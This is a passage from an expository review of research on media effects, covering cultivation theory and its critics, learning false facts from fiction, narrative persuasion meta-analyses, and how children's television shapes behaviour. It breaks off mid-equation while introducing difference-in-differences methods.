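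Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to interpret similar results. *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2019) reanalysed three rival meta-analyses and found that their results differed less than the researchers' conclusions did. In each, most of the underlying effects were probably above zero and most were small. Anderson's side calls this a risk worth reducing, while Ferguson thinks an effect that size could easily come from remaining flaws in the studies. Watching violence, as opposed to playing violent games, probably has a real but quite small effect on minor aggression, and the evidence is too weak to support an effect on violent crime.

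## How common things seem: cultivation research since the late 1960s

George Gerbner's theory of cultivation claims that long exposure to television moves viewers' beliefs towards the world it shows. Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, was interested in television as a whole and much less in the effects of any single programme. He thought that television supplied much of viewers' sense of how dangerous the world is, and that this mattered more than the aggression that a few of them might copy. He told a congressional subcommittee in 1981 that fearful people are "more easily manipulated and controlled" and may welcome repression if it promises to make them safer. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) quotes this testimony and ranks cultivation among the three most cited theories in communication research.

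### Who makes the programmes, and what is in them

Gerbner's Cultural Indicators project grew out of a study in 1967 and 1968 for a US national commission on violence. The project had three parts, covering the companies that make television, its content and its viewers.

Private companies make most television in the United States, and they earn more from larger audiences. *Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017) explains that producers therefore aim at the middle-class white mainstream, which makes their programmes rather alike. It also cites a count in which 50 companies produced 90% of American media in 1983 and six did by 2011. Violence suits this business because it holds attention, and Gerbner argued that it also sells well abroad, since it needs little translation.

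The theory depends on this sameness because it uses hours of viewing to measure how much of television's world a person has seen. That works fairly well if nearly every channel shows the same sort of world, but poorly if one viewer watches only cookery programmes and another only murder mysteries.

Each year, usually in the autumn, the researchers recorded a week of evening and weekend-morning drama on the three national networks. Two pairs of trained coders separately noted the violent acts and the major characters in every programme. By 1979 they had covered 1,674 programmes (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980, *Violence Profile No. 11*). They defined violence as any physical force that hurt or killed somebody, or credibly threatened to. This included slapstick. They also counted accidents and natural disasters, because in a drama a writer has decided who gets hurt.

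About 80% of the programmes contained violence, and that share hardly changed in 13 years. In 1979 children's weekend programmes had 17.2 violent acts an hour, about three times as many as evening drama. The population of this world was also odd:

| | Television drama | United States at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement in violence | 64% of major characters | 0.32 to 3.3 violent crimes a year per 100 people |
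| Men for every woman | 3.1 (major characters) | about 0.95 |
| Married women with a job | 19% | over 40% |

Gerbner and his colleagues say the 64% is for prime time, but their tables give about 55% for prime time and 63% with the children's programmes included. The higher of the two crime rates comes from a survey that asked people whether they had been victims, so it includes unreported crimes.

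Television is far more violent than life by any of these figures, but there is no good way to say how many times more. Dividing 64 by 0.32 gives 200, dividing it by 3.3 gives 19, and museum.tv puts prime-time crime at ten times the real rate or more. The calculations compare slapstick and earthquakes with crimes, and a character's few scenes with a person's whole year.

Television also distorts how common different jobs are. *The Role of Television in the Construction of Consumer Reality* (O'Guinn and Shrum, 1997) summarises content analyses that found far too many doctors, lawyers and rich businessmen on television and far too few manual workers. Police officers were the exception among lower-status jobs. In an early survey, Gerbner and his colleague Larry Gross asked whether 1% or 5% of working men had jobs in law enforcement. The census figure was about 1%, and 5% was closer to the share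 on television.

The researchers summarised each season in a Violence Index:

$$VI = P + 2R_p + 2R_h + V + K$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of programmes with any violence, $R_p$ and $R_h$ are the numbers of violent acts per programme and per hour, $V$ is the percentage of major characters involved in violence, and $K$ is the percentage involved in killing. For 1979 the first four terms are 81.0, 10.0, 16.2 and 62.7, and the index was 174. The percentages make up most of the total. If the networks had halved the number of violent acts that year but left the same programmes and characters violent, the index would have fallen only to about 161. Gerbner's team defended the index by arguing that its parts tend to rise and fall together, at least in evening programmes. That supports using it to compare seasons, but it is a poor guide to how much violence a viewer sees.

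Gerbner cared as much about who got hurt as about how often. In prime time, 60% of male and 40% of female major characters were involved in violence, but the women were more likely to be victims. For every older woman who hurt somebody, six were hurt. He thought this taught viewers who has power and who should be afraid.

### A question with two wrong answers

The researchers tested viewers' beliefs with questions that each had a "television answer", closer to the world shown on television, and another answer closer to official figures. They compared heavy viewers, who watched more than about four hours a day, with light viewers, who watched less than two. They then subtracted the percentage of light viewers who chose the television answer from the percentage of heavy viewers who did.

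In March 1979, researchers asked a national sample of adults whether the chance of being involved in violence in any given week was about 1 in 10, which was the television answer, or about 1 in 100. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers chose 1 in 10. Among people with high incomes, only 62% of light viewers chose it, while the share of heavy viewers who did was close to the low-income group's 84%.

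Neither answer is right. Even the higher crime rate, 3.3 per 100 people a year, gives a weekly risk of

$$\frac{3.3}{100 \times 52} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}600}$$

and the lower rate gives about 1 in 16,000. Counting an attacker for every victim would roughly double these. So the light viewers who chose the "real" answer were also much too pessimistic, unless they took "some kind of violence" to include a shove in a bar. The report also prints two wordings, one about "your chances" and one about people in general, and somebody in a quiet suburb might well answer them differently. The item can show that heavy viewers lean towards a more violent picture than light viewers do, but it cannot show how far their beliefs have moved.

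Researchers call beliefs about how often something happens or how many people do it first-order beliefs. Second-order beliefs are the general attitudes that may follow from them. The best known is the "mean world" view, which Gerbner's team measured by asking whether most people can be trusted, whether they try to be fair, and whether they try to be helpful or just look out for themselves. Heavy viewers were more mistrustful, with a correlation of 0.12.

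The original idea was that the first kind of belief produces the second. A viewer who sees too many crimes would overestimate crime and then conclude that people are dangerous. Meltzer and Schnauber (2015), in *Specific Situations or Specific People?*, note that nobody has clearly demonstrated this, though it sounds plausible.

### The critics and Gerbner's reply

In 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed Toronto neighbourhoods with different crime rates to test whether living in a dangerous area could explain both heavy viewing and fear. Once they accounted for neighbourhood crime, heavy viewing no longer predicted fear.

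In 1980 Michael Hughes reanalyzed the American national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. The team had mostly controlled for one characteristic at a time, such as age or education. This method is prone to error because people with little money tend to have less schooling, watch more television and have more reason for mistrust, and controlling for one characteristic doesn't remove the effects of the others. When Hughes controlled for several characteristics at once, most of the relationships between viewing and attitudes disappeared.

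Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same kind of data in papers of 1980 and 1981, dividing viewers into finer groups. He found that people who watched no television were more fearful and alienated than light viewers, while the heaviest viewers were less so than heavy viewers. If television frightens people, fear should rise with viewing across the whole range. Gerbner's side answered that people without television are few and unusual, which is true but doesn't explain the result for the heaviest viewers.

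Gerbner and his colleagues replied to the critics mainly by refining the theory. They pointed out that in Toronto the link between viewing and fear had not vanished everywhere and was strongest in high-crime parts of the city. They called this resonance, meaning that television affects people more when it matches what they see around them. In their own 1979 survey, they treated poor city dwellers as a stand-in for people in high-crime areas and found a correlation of 0.26 between viewing and an index of fear and beliefs about crime.

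Gerbner and his colleagues answered Hughes with a second idea, mainstreaming, which holds that heavy viewers from different groups have more similar beliefs than light viewers from the same groups. Television can therefore strengthen a belief in one group and weaken it in another, and the effects cancel out in an overall average. White respondents who watched more were more mistrustful. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white ones overall, but those who watched more were less mistrustful than those who watched less, with a correlation of −0.10. On a measure of alienation, the correlation with viewing was 0.14 among people who had been to college, even with all the controls applied at once, and roughly zero among everyone else.

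Both ideas are reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute. Let $H_1$ and $L_1$ be the percentages of heavy and light viewers in a fearful group who give the television answer, and $H_2$ and $L_2$ the percentages in a less fearful group. Then

$$\text{mainstreaming: } H_1 - H_2 < L_1 - L_2$$

$$\text{resonance: } H_1 - L_1 > H_2 - L_2, \ \text{ which is the same as } \ H_1 - H_2 > L_1 - L_2$$

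Mainstreaming and resonance predict opposite results for a group that starts out more fearful, and the 1979 survey produced both. Rich and poor people's answers about the chance of violence converged as they watched more, which the researchers called mainstreaming. People in large cities were already the most afraid of walking alone at night, and they also had the strongest link between viewing and fear, which the researchers called resonance. The researchers wrote that results in the unexpected direction could be "powerful and pervasive support" for the theory. Hirsch objected that almost any result would then count in its favour. Either idea can be tested if researchers say beforehand which groups and questions it applies to, but here they mostly decided after seeing the data.

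The correlation between viewing and mistrust shrank but remained statistically significant when critics applied all the controls at once. Jamieson and Romer cite a 1990s meta-analysis by Michael Morgan, one of Gerbner's co-authors, which found a small average effect of 0.091 across two decades of studies. The evidence for this small average link between viewing and belief is more secure than the evidence for much larger gaps in particular groups.

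### Why invented examples count

For the first two decades of cultivation research, researchers had little explanation for how television could change viewers' estimates of how common things are, given that viewers know a drama is made up. L. J. Shrum, a consumer psychologist, offered an explanation based on the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. When people estimate how common something is, they think of examples, and the more easily examples come to mind, the higher their estimate.

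Suppose a survey asks a woman what share of American workers are police officers. A few officers come to mind almost at once, and she bases her estimate on how quickly they did. If she watches four hours of television a day, most of them may be fictional. She could leave those out and estimate again, but that takes effort, and the question doesn't prompt her to consider where she saw them. She can therefore overestimate the share without believing that the dramas are true.

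O'Guinn and Shrum looked for signs of this in beliefs about wealth. In a survey, people who watched more television gave higher estimates of how common the possessions and habits of affluent Americans are. The researchers also compared students who watched a great deal of soap opera with students who watched almost none. The soap opera viewers gave higher estimates and reached them faster. The speed is what one would expect if examples came to mind more easily for them. But the students had chosen their own viewing, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

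Experiments that test where people's examples come from are stronger evidence. *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions* (Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn, 1998) reports two studies in which heavy viewers' beliefs were closer than light viewers' to what television shows. The difference shrank when the researchers drew people's attention to television before asking for the estimates. Living in a dangerous neighbourhood cannot explain why it shrank, because a reminder about television doesn't change where people live. The obvious reading is that heavy viewers had been using television examples and discounted them once reminded. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were after and lowered their answers.

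Shrum got a similar result in 2001 by making people think harder. He asked one group of students to answer as accurately as possible and said he would grade and discuss their answers afterwards. He told another group to give the first answer that came to mind. The link between viewing and estimates was weaker among the careful students, and in some cases it reversed. Heavy viewers who are trying to be accurate may discount what they have seen on television too much.

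In both sets of experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the reminder or the instructions, but not the years of viewing. The results are therefore good evidence about how viewers produce an estimate, but only indirect evidence that television supplied the examples they use. They also suggest that many people do not have a false figure stored in memory. On Shrum's account, people form an estimate when somebody asks, and a different question could produce a better one. This limits what we can infer from the surveys about how people behave when nobody is asking.

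The type of interview should also affect how people answer, because a telephone interview moves quickly, while an interviewer in the room encourages more effort. Meltzer and Schnauber surveyed 824 Germans by telephone, face to face or on paper, and found that the size of the cultivation effect varied with the type of interview and with education. Correlations in this field therefore depend partly on how the researchers asked the question.

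The explanation assumes that watching more television makes examples come to mind more easily, but the evidence for this is still mixed. Busselle (1997) found signs that people gave higher estimates when examples came to mind more easily, but no relationship between that ease and how much television they watched. Busselle and Shrum (2003) did find one, for things television shows often. The explanation also covers only first-order beliefs. Shrum thinks viewers form attitudes such as mistrust while watching, so paying closer attention could strengthen the effect instead of weakening it.

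### Five decades of studies together

In *Television, Continuity, and Change*, Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan (2021) pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 samples and found an average correlation (r) of 0.107. Most samples supplied several effect sizes, and those from the same people are not independent, so the researchers used a statistical model that separates variation within samples from variation between them.

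The average effect barely changed from one decade to the next and varied little with most features of the studies. Overall viewing predicted beliefs better than viewing of particular genres did, as Gerbner would have expected, although this advantage has weakened over time. Effects were larger in small samples, a warning sign of publication bias that also appeared in the research on aggression. They were also larger in studies that used questionnaires, which fits Shrum's account poorly because people filling in a questionnaire have time to think.

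Hermann and his colleagues take the stability as a sign that television's basic message has lasted through cable and streaming. But if heavy viewers have always differed from other people in some way that the controls miss, that would also produce a small, steady correlation, whatever programs were on. The content has certainly changed. In the popular dramas that Jamieson and Romer coded, violence fell steeply from 1972 to the mid-1990s and then rose again. A stable average across dozens of topics is consistent with both interpretations.

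*Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023), a later study by the same team, pooled 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an average of 0.123. On social media, exposure to specific content predicted beliefs better than general use did, the reverse of the pattern for television. That makes sense if two people who each spend three hours a day on the same app see almost entirely different content.

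### Does television cause the beliefs?

Pooling 406 samples makes the estimate of the correlation more precise, but it doesn't fix a flaw that most of the studies share. They measured viewing and beliefs at the same time, so they can't be used to establish that viewing shaped the beliefs. Frightened people may watch more television, and people may choose programmes that match what they already think.

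Gerbner thought it was a mistake to demand an experiment. Nearly everyone watches television, so there is no unexposed group to compare viewers with, and a test that looks for change will miss the effect of a medium that keeps beliefs stable. If light viewers have also absorbed most of the message, comparing them with heavy viewers understates the effect. That could be true, but the same surveys cannot show it, and the possibility is no reason to treat a correlation of 0.107 as if it were larger.

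Gerbner's team questioned the same 349 New Jersey schoolchildren in successive years and reported that television made adolescents more apprehensive about violence a year later. As in the long-term studies of aggression, something else in the children's lives could have caused both the viewing and the worry.

Jamieson and Romer tried to avoid the differences between heavy and light viewers by comparing years instead of people. They coded the violence in 475 hours of popular drama from 1972 to 2010 and matched it with 25 years of Gallup polls on whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where people would be afraid to walk alone at night. They removed the long-term trend from each series to test whether unusually violent years on television were also unusually fearful years for the public. The kind of person who watches a lot of television changes little from year to year, so differences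 between heavy and light viewers cannot explain a match between violence and fear.

Jamieson and Romer found that people were more fearful in years when television was more violent, even after controlling for the national crime rate. But television violence did not predict whether people thought local crime had gone up. Real crime did predict that belief, and was related to fear only through it. This is a problem for the original theory, in which television frightens people by changing their estimates of how common crime is. Jamieson and Romer suggest that drama frightens viewers directly, by drawing them into the story.

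Twenty-five data points are not many, and something else that varies from year to year, such as news coverage, could explain the correlation. Gallup also asked only whether there was more crime than a year ago, so a viewer could greatly overestimate the amount of crime and still answer "no". The study is therefore better evidence that television drama and fear are correlated than that drama does not affect viewers' estimates of crime.

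News is a serious rival explanation in this literature. Jamieson and Romer review studies in which television news, especially local news, predicted fear of crime better than total viewing did, and one American survey in which crime dramas were only weakly related to fear. Some of the best causal evidence also concerns news. In *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, Nicola Mastrorocco and Luigi Minale (2018) studied Italy's switch to digital television, which happened in different regions at different times. The switch gave people many more channels and drew them away from the main ones, some of which covered crime heavily. Concern about crime then fell, mostly among older people. Viewers' fear of crime cannot have caused the switch, so the finding supports the idea that the media affect how serious a problem seems, but it is little evidence about fiction.

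Eunji Kim, a political scientist, has the most direct experimental evidence on entertainment. Her subject is economic mobility, which many Americans overestimate. In surveys by Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso (2018), Americans estimated on average that about 12% of children from the poorest fifth of families would reach the richest fifth as adults. The real figure is about 8%. In *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility* (2023), Kim points to the many popular programmes in which ordinary people become rich or famous through talent and effort, such as *Shark Tank*, where entrepreneurs pitch to investors, and *America's Got Talent*.

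Kim analysed what such programmes show, surveyed their viewers, and ran experiments online and in a mobile laboratory. People who watched one of these programmes believed more strongly in the American Dream than people who watched something unrelated, and were more likely to credit the rich with their own success. Because the experiments assigned people at random, optimists choosing optimistic television can't explain the difference. Regular viewers in her surveys were also more optimistic. Kim developed the argument further in a 2025 book, *The American Mirage*.

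The experiments measured beliefs soon after a single viewing, so they cannot show how long the change lasts or whether years of watching add to it. They also measured general faith in getting ahead more than numerical estimates, so the result is closer to second-order beliefs.

The contestants on these programmes are real, and some do become rich. A viewer who discounted all fiction would still be misled about how often this happens, because the producers choose the winners' stories and leave out nearly everybody else. Skewed selection can distort a base rate even when every example is true, and this also applies to the footage used to train a video model.

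## What people take from stories they know are invented, from the 1990s

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people discount what they learn from stories they know are invented. They put false statements into the stories and then ask readers what is true.

### False facts in short stories

In *What Readers Bring to the Processing of Fictional Texts* (1997), Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis gave students a story whose characters discuss real-world topics in passing. Some of the characters' remarks are false, such as that mental illness is contagious, and nobody in the story gives a good reason for them. Students who read these remarks became more inclined to agree with them, but only if the story took place at a university other than their own. In three exact replications in 1999, readers again moved towards the false claims, but the story's setting made no consistent difference.

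Agreement on a rating scale is a soft measure, so later researchers asked questions with right answers. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories and then took a general knowledge test. People were more likely to give an answer if they had read it in a story, whether it was right or wrong, and repeated reading strengthened the effect. They knew they were using the stories, but they also came to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that people rarely give without having read the story.

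*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023) gives an idea of the size of the effect. In its first experiment, 72 students read two stories containing 24 facts. A character might say he wanted to cross the world's largest ocean and call it the Pacific, call it the Atlantic, or not name it. On the test, students were told to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer. They gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when the story had contained it, compared with 4.6% when the story had left the answer out. Correct answers fell from 30.6% to 21.2%.

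The students were also slightly less likely to repeat errors from a narrator who seemed unreliable. They repeated 32.3% of the errors of a narrator who admitted to forgetting things and ignoring lessons at school, compared with 40.6% of the errors of one who boasted of a good memory.

Knowing the right answer doesn't protect people much either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested people's knowledge two weeks before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". When tested again afterwards, some people who had first answered correctly, even with great confidence, gave the story's answer. But a wrong answer in a quiz may be only the first name that came to mind, as with the police officers in Shrum's account of television viewers' estimates, rather than a firm belief. People in these experiments also had little to lose by being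 wrong.

### Does the effect grow?

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested whether such beliefs last. They expected a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. This can happen when people remember what they read but forget their reason to doubt it, which in this case is that the story was made up.

The 81 participants in Cologne each read 19 pages of fiction. Fifty-eight read a story about a student's kidnapping, which turns out to be a hoax by his friends and parents. The story contained eight true and eight false statements on matters such as whether exercise strengthens the heart. The other 23 read an extract from an unrelated novel. Participants rated their agreement with the statements on a nine-point scale, half of them straight away and half two weeks later.

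People who had read false statements endorsed the truth 0.34 points less than the control group immediately after reading. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.61 points. True statements made no reliable difference at either time. Appel and Richter concluded that the influence of the false statements had grown.

The evidence for growth is thinner than the title suggests. Each of the two averages has a standard error of 0.13, and they come from different people, so the increase divided by its own standard error is roughly

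$$\frac{0.61 - 0.34}{\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.13^2}} \approx 1.5$$

Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. The gap between true and false statements did pass this test. It widened from 0.34 to 0.76, partly because agreement with the true ones rose. Appel and Richter also found that false statements made readers less certain at first and that their certainty recovered later, but the change over time was again too small to separate from chance. The experiment does give good evidence that the false beliefs had not faded after two weeks.

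### History films and the warnings that work

Films can have the same effect. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues gave students short, accurate texts about historical events and showed them clips from popular films about some of them. Each clip lasted about five minutes and contained one detail that matched the text and one that contradicted it. A week later the researchers tested the students on the texts.

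Jarrett (2009), in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*, reports that students' memory for a fact in a text was about 50% better when a film had also shown it. When the film had contradicted the text, students gave the film's version up to half the time, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*. Many were confident in these answers, and some thought they had read them in the text.

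Before each clip, some students received a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, but it didn't help. Others learned exactly which detail was wrong, and they made far fewer errors. Butler told Live Science that people might forget a warning like this after more than a week and remember only the film's version, which would be a sleeper effect.

Experiments with written stories also found that general warnings don't help. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tried warning students about errors in advance, then giving them easier stories to free up their attention, and neither made a difference. Readers did learn fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still learned some. In a follow-up to Butler's work, Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) told viewers to watch for inaccuracies in history films, a common classroom exercise,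 and found that this didn't reduce the misinformation they learned.

Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, went further and printed the doubtful phrases in red. Readers then used the errors more often. They could see which phrases were in doubt but still had to decide whether each one was true, which students given Butler's specific warnings did not have to do. The red type presumably also made the phrases more memorable.

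### Why stories persuade

On one account, stories persuade because people don't argue with them. Someone reading a political column looks for flaws in it, especially if she disagrees, but someone reading about a kidnapped student wants to know whether the student escapes. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, attribute this to transportation, a reader's or viewer's absorption in a story. A transported reader pictures the events, feels for the characters and stops noticing the room around her. She has little attention left for objections, and the events feel more like her own experience.

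Green and Brock used a questionnaire to measure transportation, or how absorbed readers were in a story. One of their stories describes a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story supports, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In a second experiment, with 69 people, absorbed readers marked fewer passages as seeming false. These are only correlations, and a reader who already fears psychiatric patients may become absorbed in such a story more easily. In the last of the four experiments, with 258 people, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs changed less. The instructions could also have made them take in less of the story, so the experiment doesn't quite establish that absorption itself changes beliefs.

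The rival account is that people believe what they read by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in the early 1990s that understanding a statement involves briefly accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. Gerrig applied this to fiction. In *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, Gerrig and Rapp (2004) argue that readers have to construct disbelief, rather than suspend it as people often say, and that they continue to accept a claim if they don't make that effort.

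The effects of the warnings seem to fit the second account better. A general warning should have worked if readers only lacked a motive to argue. If they must reject each claim separately, a general warning would help little, but stopping to mark every error should help, and it did. People who enjoy thinking hard were also no better at resisting the false statements in Appel and Richter's experiment. However, these studies mostly tested stray facts that a reader has no reason to care about, whereas Green and Brock asked about opinions that the plot supported. Both accounts could be right, with absorption mattering more for the opinions.

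Neither gives the label "fiction" much protective force, and the label has in fact done little. In Green and Brock's experiments it generally made no difference whether people thought they were reading fact or fiction. Appel and Malečkar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, added a third label, telling some readers that the story was a fake that its author had passed off as true. All three versions changed readers' beliefs. (Whether a similar label helps a language model keep fact and fiction apart is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test.)

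### How large the effects are

The broadest recent estimate comes from Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*. They pooled 77 randomised comparisons from 57 papers, with 24,380 participants in all, covering films, television, radio dramas and podcasts but not written stories. In 63 of the comparisons, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. These gave an average effect of 0.236 standard deviations in the direction of the story's message. For two groups of equal size, a difference of $d$ standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of

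$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}} = \frac{0.236}{\sqrt{0.236^2 + 4}} \approx 0.12$$

This figure is close to the 0.107 from research on television viewing and beliefs, but probably by coincidence, because that number comes from comparing people's viewing habits and this one from assigning people particular programmes.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.316 | 0.082 to 0.550 |
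| Intentions | 0.299 | 0.114 to 0.484 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.149 to 0.404 |
| Behaviour | 0.210 | 0.008 to 0.411 |
| Priorities (how much an issue matters) | 0.163 | −0.129 to 0.455 |
| Perceived norms | 0.058 | −0.185 to 0.301 |

Programmes made only to entertain, which include most television, had about the same effect as those designed to persuade (0.241 against 0.233). The evidence is weakest for norms, which only eight studies measured. The estimates for descriptive norms (0.02) and injunctive norms (0.08) are both compatible with no effect. Dramas that run for months may affect norms more than a single film does, and researchers have studied such dramas in whole populations.

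Several details of the analysis should lower expectations. The average effect was 0.322 in laboratories, where people had to watch, and 0.112 in the field, where the estimate was not reliably different from zero. When it was unclear which way a story should influence people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction. Effects recorded this way average above zero even if the story did nothing, which will have inflated the overall average by an unknown amount. They also found that effects shrank in almost every study that measured them both early and late, so a sleeper effect may occur in particular cases but isn't the usual pattern.

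Stories may be no more persuasive than plain messages. In fourteen comparisons of a story with a plain message that had the same content, the difference was not statistically significant, though fourteen is too few to rule out a real advantage. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them.

### Lessons that children miss

All of these averages measure movement towards the message that adults found in the story. A young child may take a different message from the same programme.

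In *Be Kind to Three-Legged Dogs*, Mares and Acosta (2008) tested this with an episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog*. Clifford's friends meet a three-legged dog and are wary of him at first, then learn to accept him. The episode was meant to teach children to accept people who are different, but most of the American kindergartners who watched it took it to be about dogs.

In *Evaluating the Effect of Educational Media Exposure on Aggression in Early Childhood*, Ostrov, Gentile and Mullins (2013) followed children from about age three and a half, with observers, teachers and parents judging their behaviour. Children who watched more educational programmes became more relationally aggressive over time, which means hurting others through friendships, for example by leaving a child out or threatening not to be her friend. Parents' reports showed the same increase more than two years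 later. Earlier research had linked educational programmes to relational aggression in young children but not to physical aggression.

The structure of these plots is one likely reason. A cartoon about a new girl at school, for example, might spend ten minutes showing the others refusing to sit with her, whispering about her and inventing a rule that keeps her out of the game. In the last two minutes somebody explains that this was unkind, and they all play together. A child who watches this sees one apology and several ways to exclude somebody, each acted out in detail by characters she likes. In Bandura's terms, the exclusion gets more of her attention, is easier to remember and is easy to reproduce. To learn the lesson, she has to connect the ending with what went before, see that it means the earlier behaviour was wrong, and apply it to children who look nothing like the characters. A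 three-year-old may not manage this, although adults do it without noticing.

This remains an inference because Ostrov and his colleagues did not assign children to programmes or vary how much conflict the programmes contained. Parents who rely on educational television may also differ from other parents in ways that affect their children's aggression. Still, the result is specific to the kind of aggression such programmes tend to show, and a general difference between families would not obviously explain that.

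A story's ending also affects what children take from it. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues tested 268 children aged three to seven. Each child played a game of guessing a hidden toy from its sound. The experimenter told the child not to peek and then left the room briefly, and many children peeked. The experimenter came back, read the child a story and asked them to say truthfully whether they had looked. Children were more likely to confess after hearing how George Washington admitted chopping down his father's cherry tree than after *The Tortoise and the Hare*, which isn't about lying. *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which lying ends badly, did not have this effect.

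Washington's father praises him for telling the truth. When the researchers rewrote the ending to stress the negative consequences of lying, the story no longer made children more likely to admit that they had peeked. In Bandura's 1965 film, seeing a man punished did make children less willing to copy him, but those children only had to refrain from something. The children who had peeked were already in trouble. A story about a punished liar may have reminded them that adults punish, and it did not show them that confessing was safe.

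In *Do Storybooks with Anthropomorphized Animal Characters Promote Prosocial Behaviors in Young Children?*, Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) read four- to six-year-olds either a book in which a raccoon learns to share, the same book with human children drawn in place of the animals, or a book about seeds. Before and after the reading, each child could give some stickers to a child who would get none. Sharing rose after the version with humans and fell after the other two. Among the children who heard about the raccoon, those who saw the animals as more like people gave more. The result needs repeating, since the study had only about a hundred children in three groups, but it suggests that many small children take a story about a raccoon to be mostly about raccoons, which fits the literal reading that Mares and Acosta found.

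### Programmes that do teach kindness

Television can still teach good behaviour. *Positive Effects of Television on Children's Social Interactions* (Mares and Woodard, 2005) pooled 34 studies with 5,473 children. Children who watched prosocial programmes, which show people helping, sharing or getting along, behaved better towards others and had more favourable attitudes to them. The effects were weak to moderate and were strongest for altruism. Studies of altruism often showed a character giving something away and then offered the viewer a chance to do the same, so a child could succeed by copying the act without grasping a moral. *A Meta-Analysis of Prosocial Media on Prosocial Behavior, Aggression, and Empathic Concern* (Coyne, Padilla-Walker and colleagues, 2018) pooled 72 studies and also found more helpful behaviour and less aggression.

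The most useful single study changed what children watched without reducing how much they watched. In *Modifying Media Content for Preschool Children*, Christakis, Garrison and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 565 parents of three- to five-year-olds and helped one group replace violent programmes with educational and prosocial ones. After six months, that group's children scored 2.11 points better than the others on a scale of social behaviour, and the benefit seemed greatest for boys from poorer families. This avoids the problem with the San Jose trial, where children also cut their total screen time. However, the parents filled in the questionnaires and knew that they had made an effort, which could have biased their answers. The trial also can't show whether the gain came from adding the new programmes or removing the violent ones.

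Young children learn more from a story when an adult explains what the plot leaves out. Rasmussen, Shafer and colleagues (2016) had 127 young children watch either *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, a cartoon about handling feelings, or a nature programme for two weeks. The cartoon improved measures such as empathy, but only among children whose parents regularly talked with them about what they watched.

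These findings are easier to reconcile with Ostrov's than they first seem. "Educational" and "prosocial" describe a programme's purpose, but a child learns from what it shows. A programme full of people helping each other gives a child kind acts to copy, while one about the importance of helping may mostly show people refusing to help.

### What stays in the fantasy world

Children don't apply everything they hear in a story to real life. In *Learning to Learn From Stories*, Walker, Gopnik and Ganea (2015) read stories to 108 preschool children. Each story contained the same sort of invented cause and effect, but some children heard it in a realistic story and others in a story full of impossible events. Children who heard the realistic story were more likely to say that the cause would work in real life. Three-year-olds made this distinction to some extent, and five-year-olds made it better.

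It is sensible for a child who can't check a story's claims to trust them less if animals talk and people fly in it, because that world's other laws may not hold here either. Richert and Smith (2011), in *Preschoolers' Quarantining of Fantasy Stories*, found that children were less likely to use a solution to a problem if they had heard it in a fantasy story than in a story about real people. In *Amazing Stories* (2014), Rapp, Hinze and colleagues put false facts into stories with fantastic or ordinary settings, and adult readers also relied less on the errors from the fantastic ones. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) lists reasoning about content among the ways people keep fact and fiction separate, along with remembering where they learned something and tagging the memory itself as fiction.

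The rule depends on how closely a story resembles the real world, which is a poor guide to whether a particular claim in it is true. A talking raccoon makes children sceptical of a sound lesson about sharing, while a realistic police drama gives viewers no such reason for doubt, however rare its gunfights are outside television. The rule also seems to apply more to how the world works than to what people can do in it, since even the woman dressed as a cat made Bandura's nursery-school children more aggressive.

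## Serial drama and changed norms: field studies from the 2000s

In the 2000s, economists and psychologists began to measure how serial dramas, which can run for months or years, affect whole populations. Some used the spread of a broadcast signal as a natural experiment, and others randomly assigned people or villages to programmes.

### How a late signal helps

Take two invented districts. Television reaches the first in 1980 and the second in 1990. Between 1979 and 1985, births in the first district fall from 12 to 9 a year per 100 women. Television might be responsible, but so might schools or the contraceptive pill. In the second district, which has no television yet, births fall from 14 to 12 over the same years. If the first district would also have fallen by 2 without television, then television accounts for the remaining 1:

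$$(9 - 12) - (12 - 14) = -1$$

Economists call this difference-in-differences. With thousands of districts they estimate it by regression:

$$y_{at} = \beta G_{at} + \gamma X_{at} + \mu_a + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{at}$$

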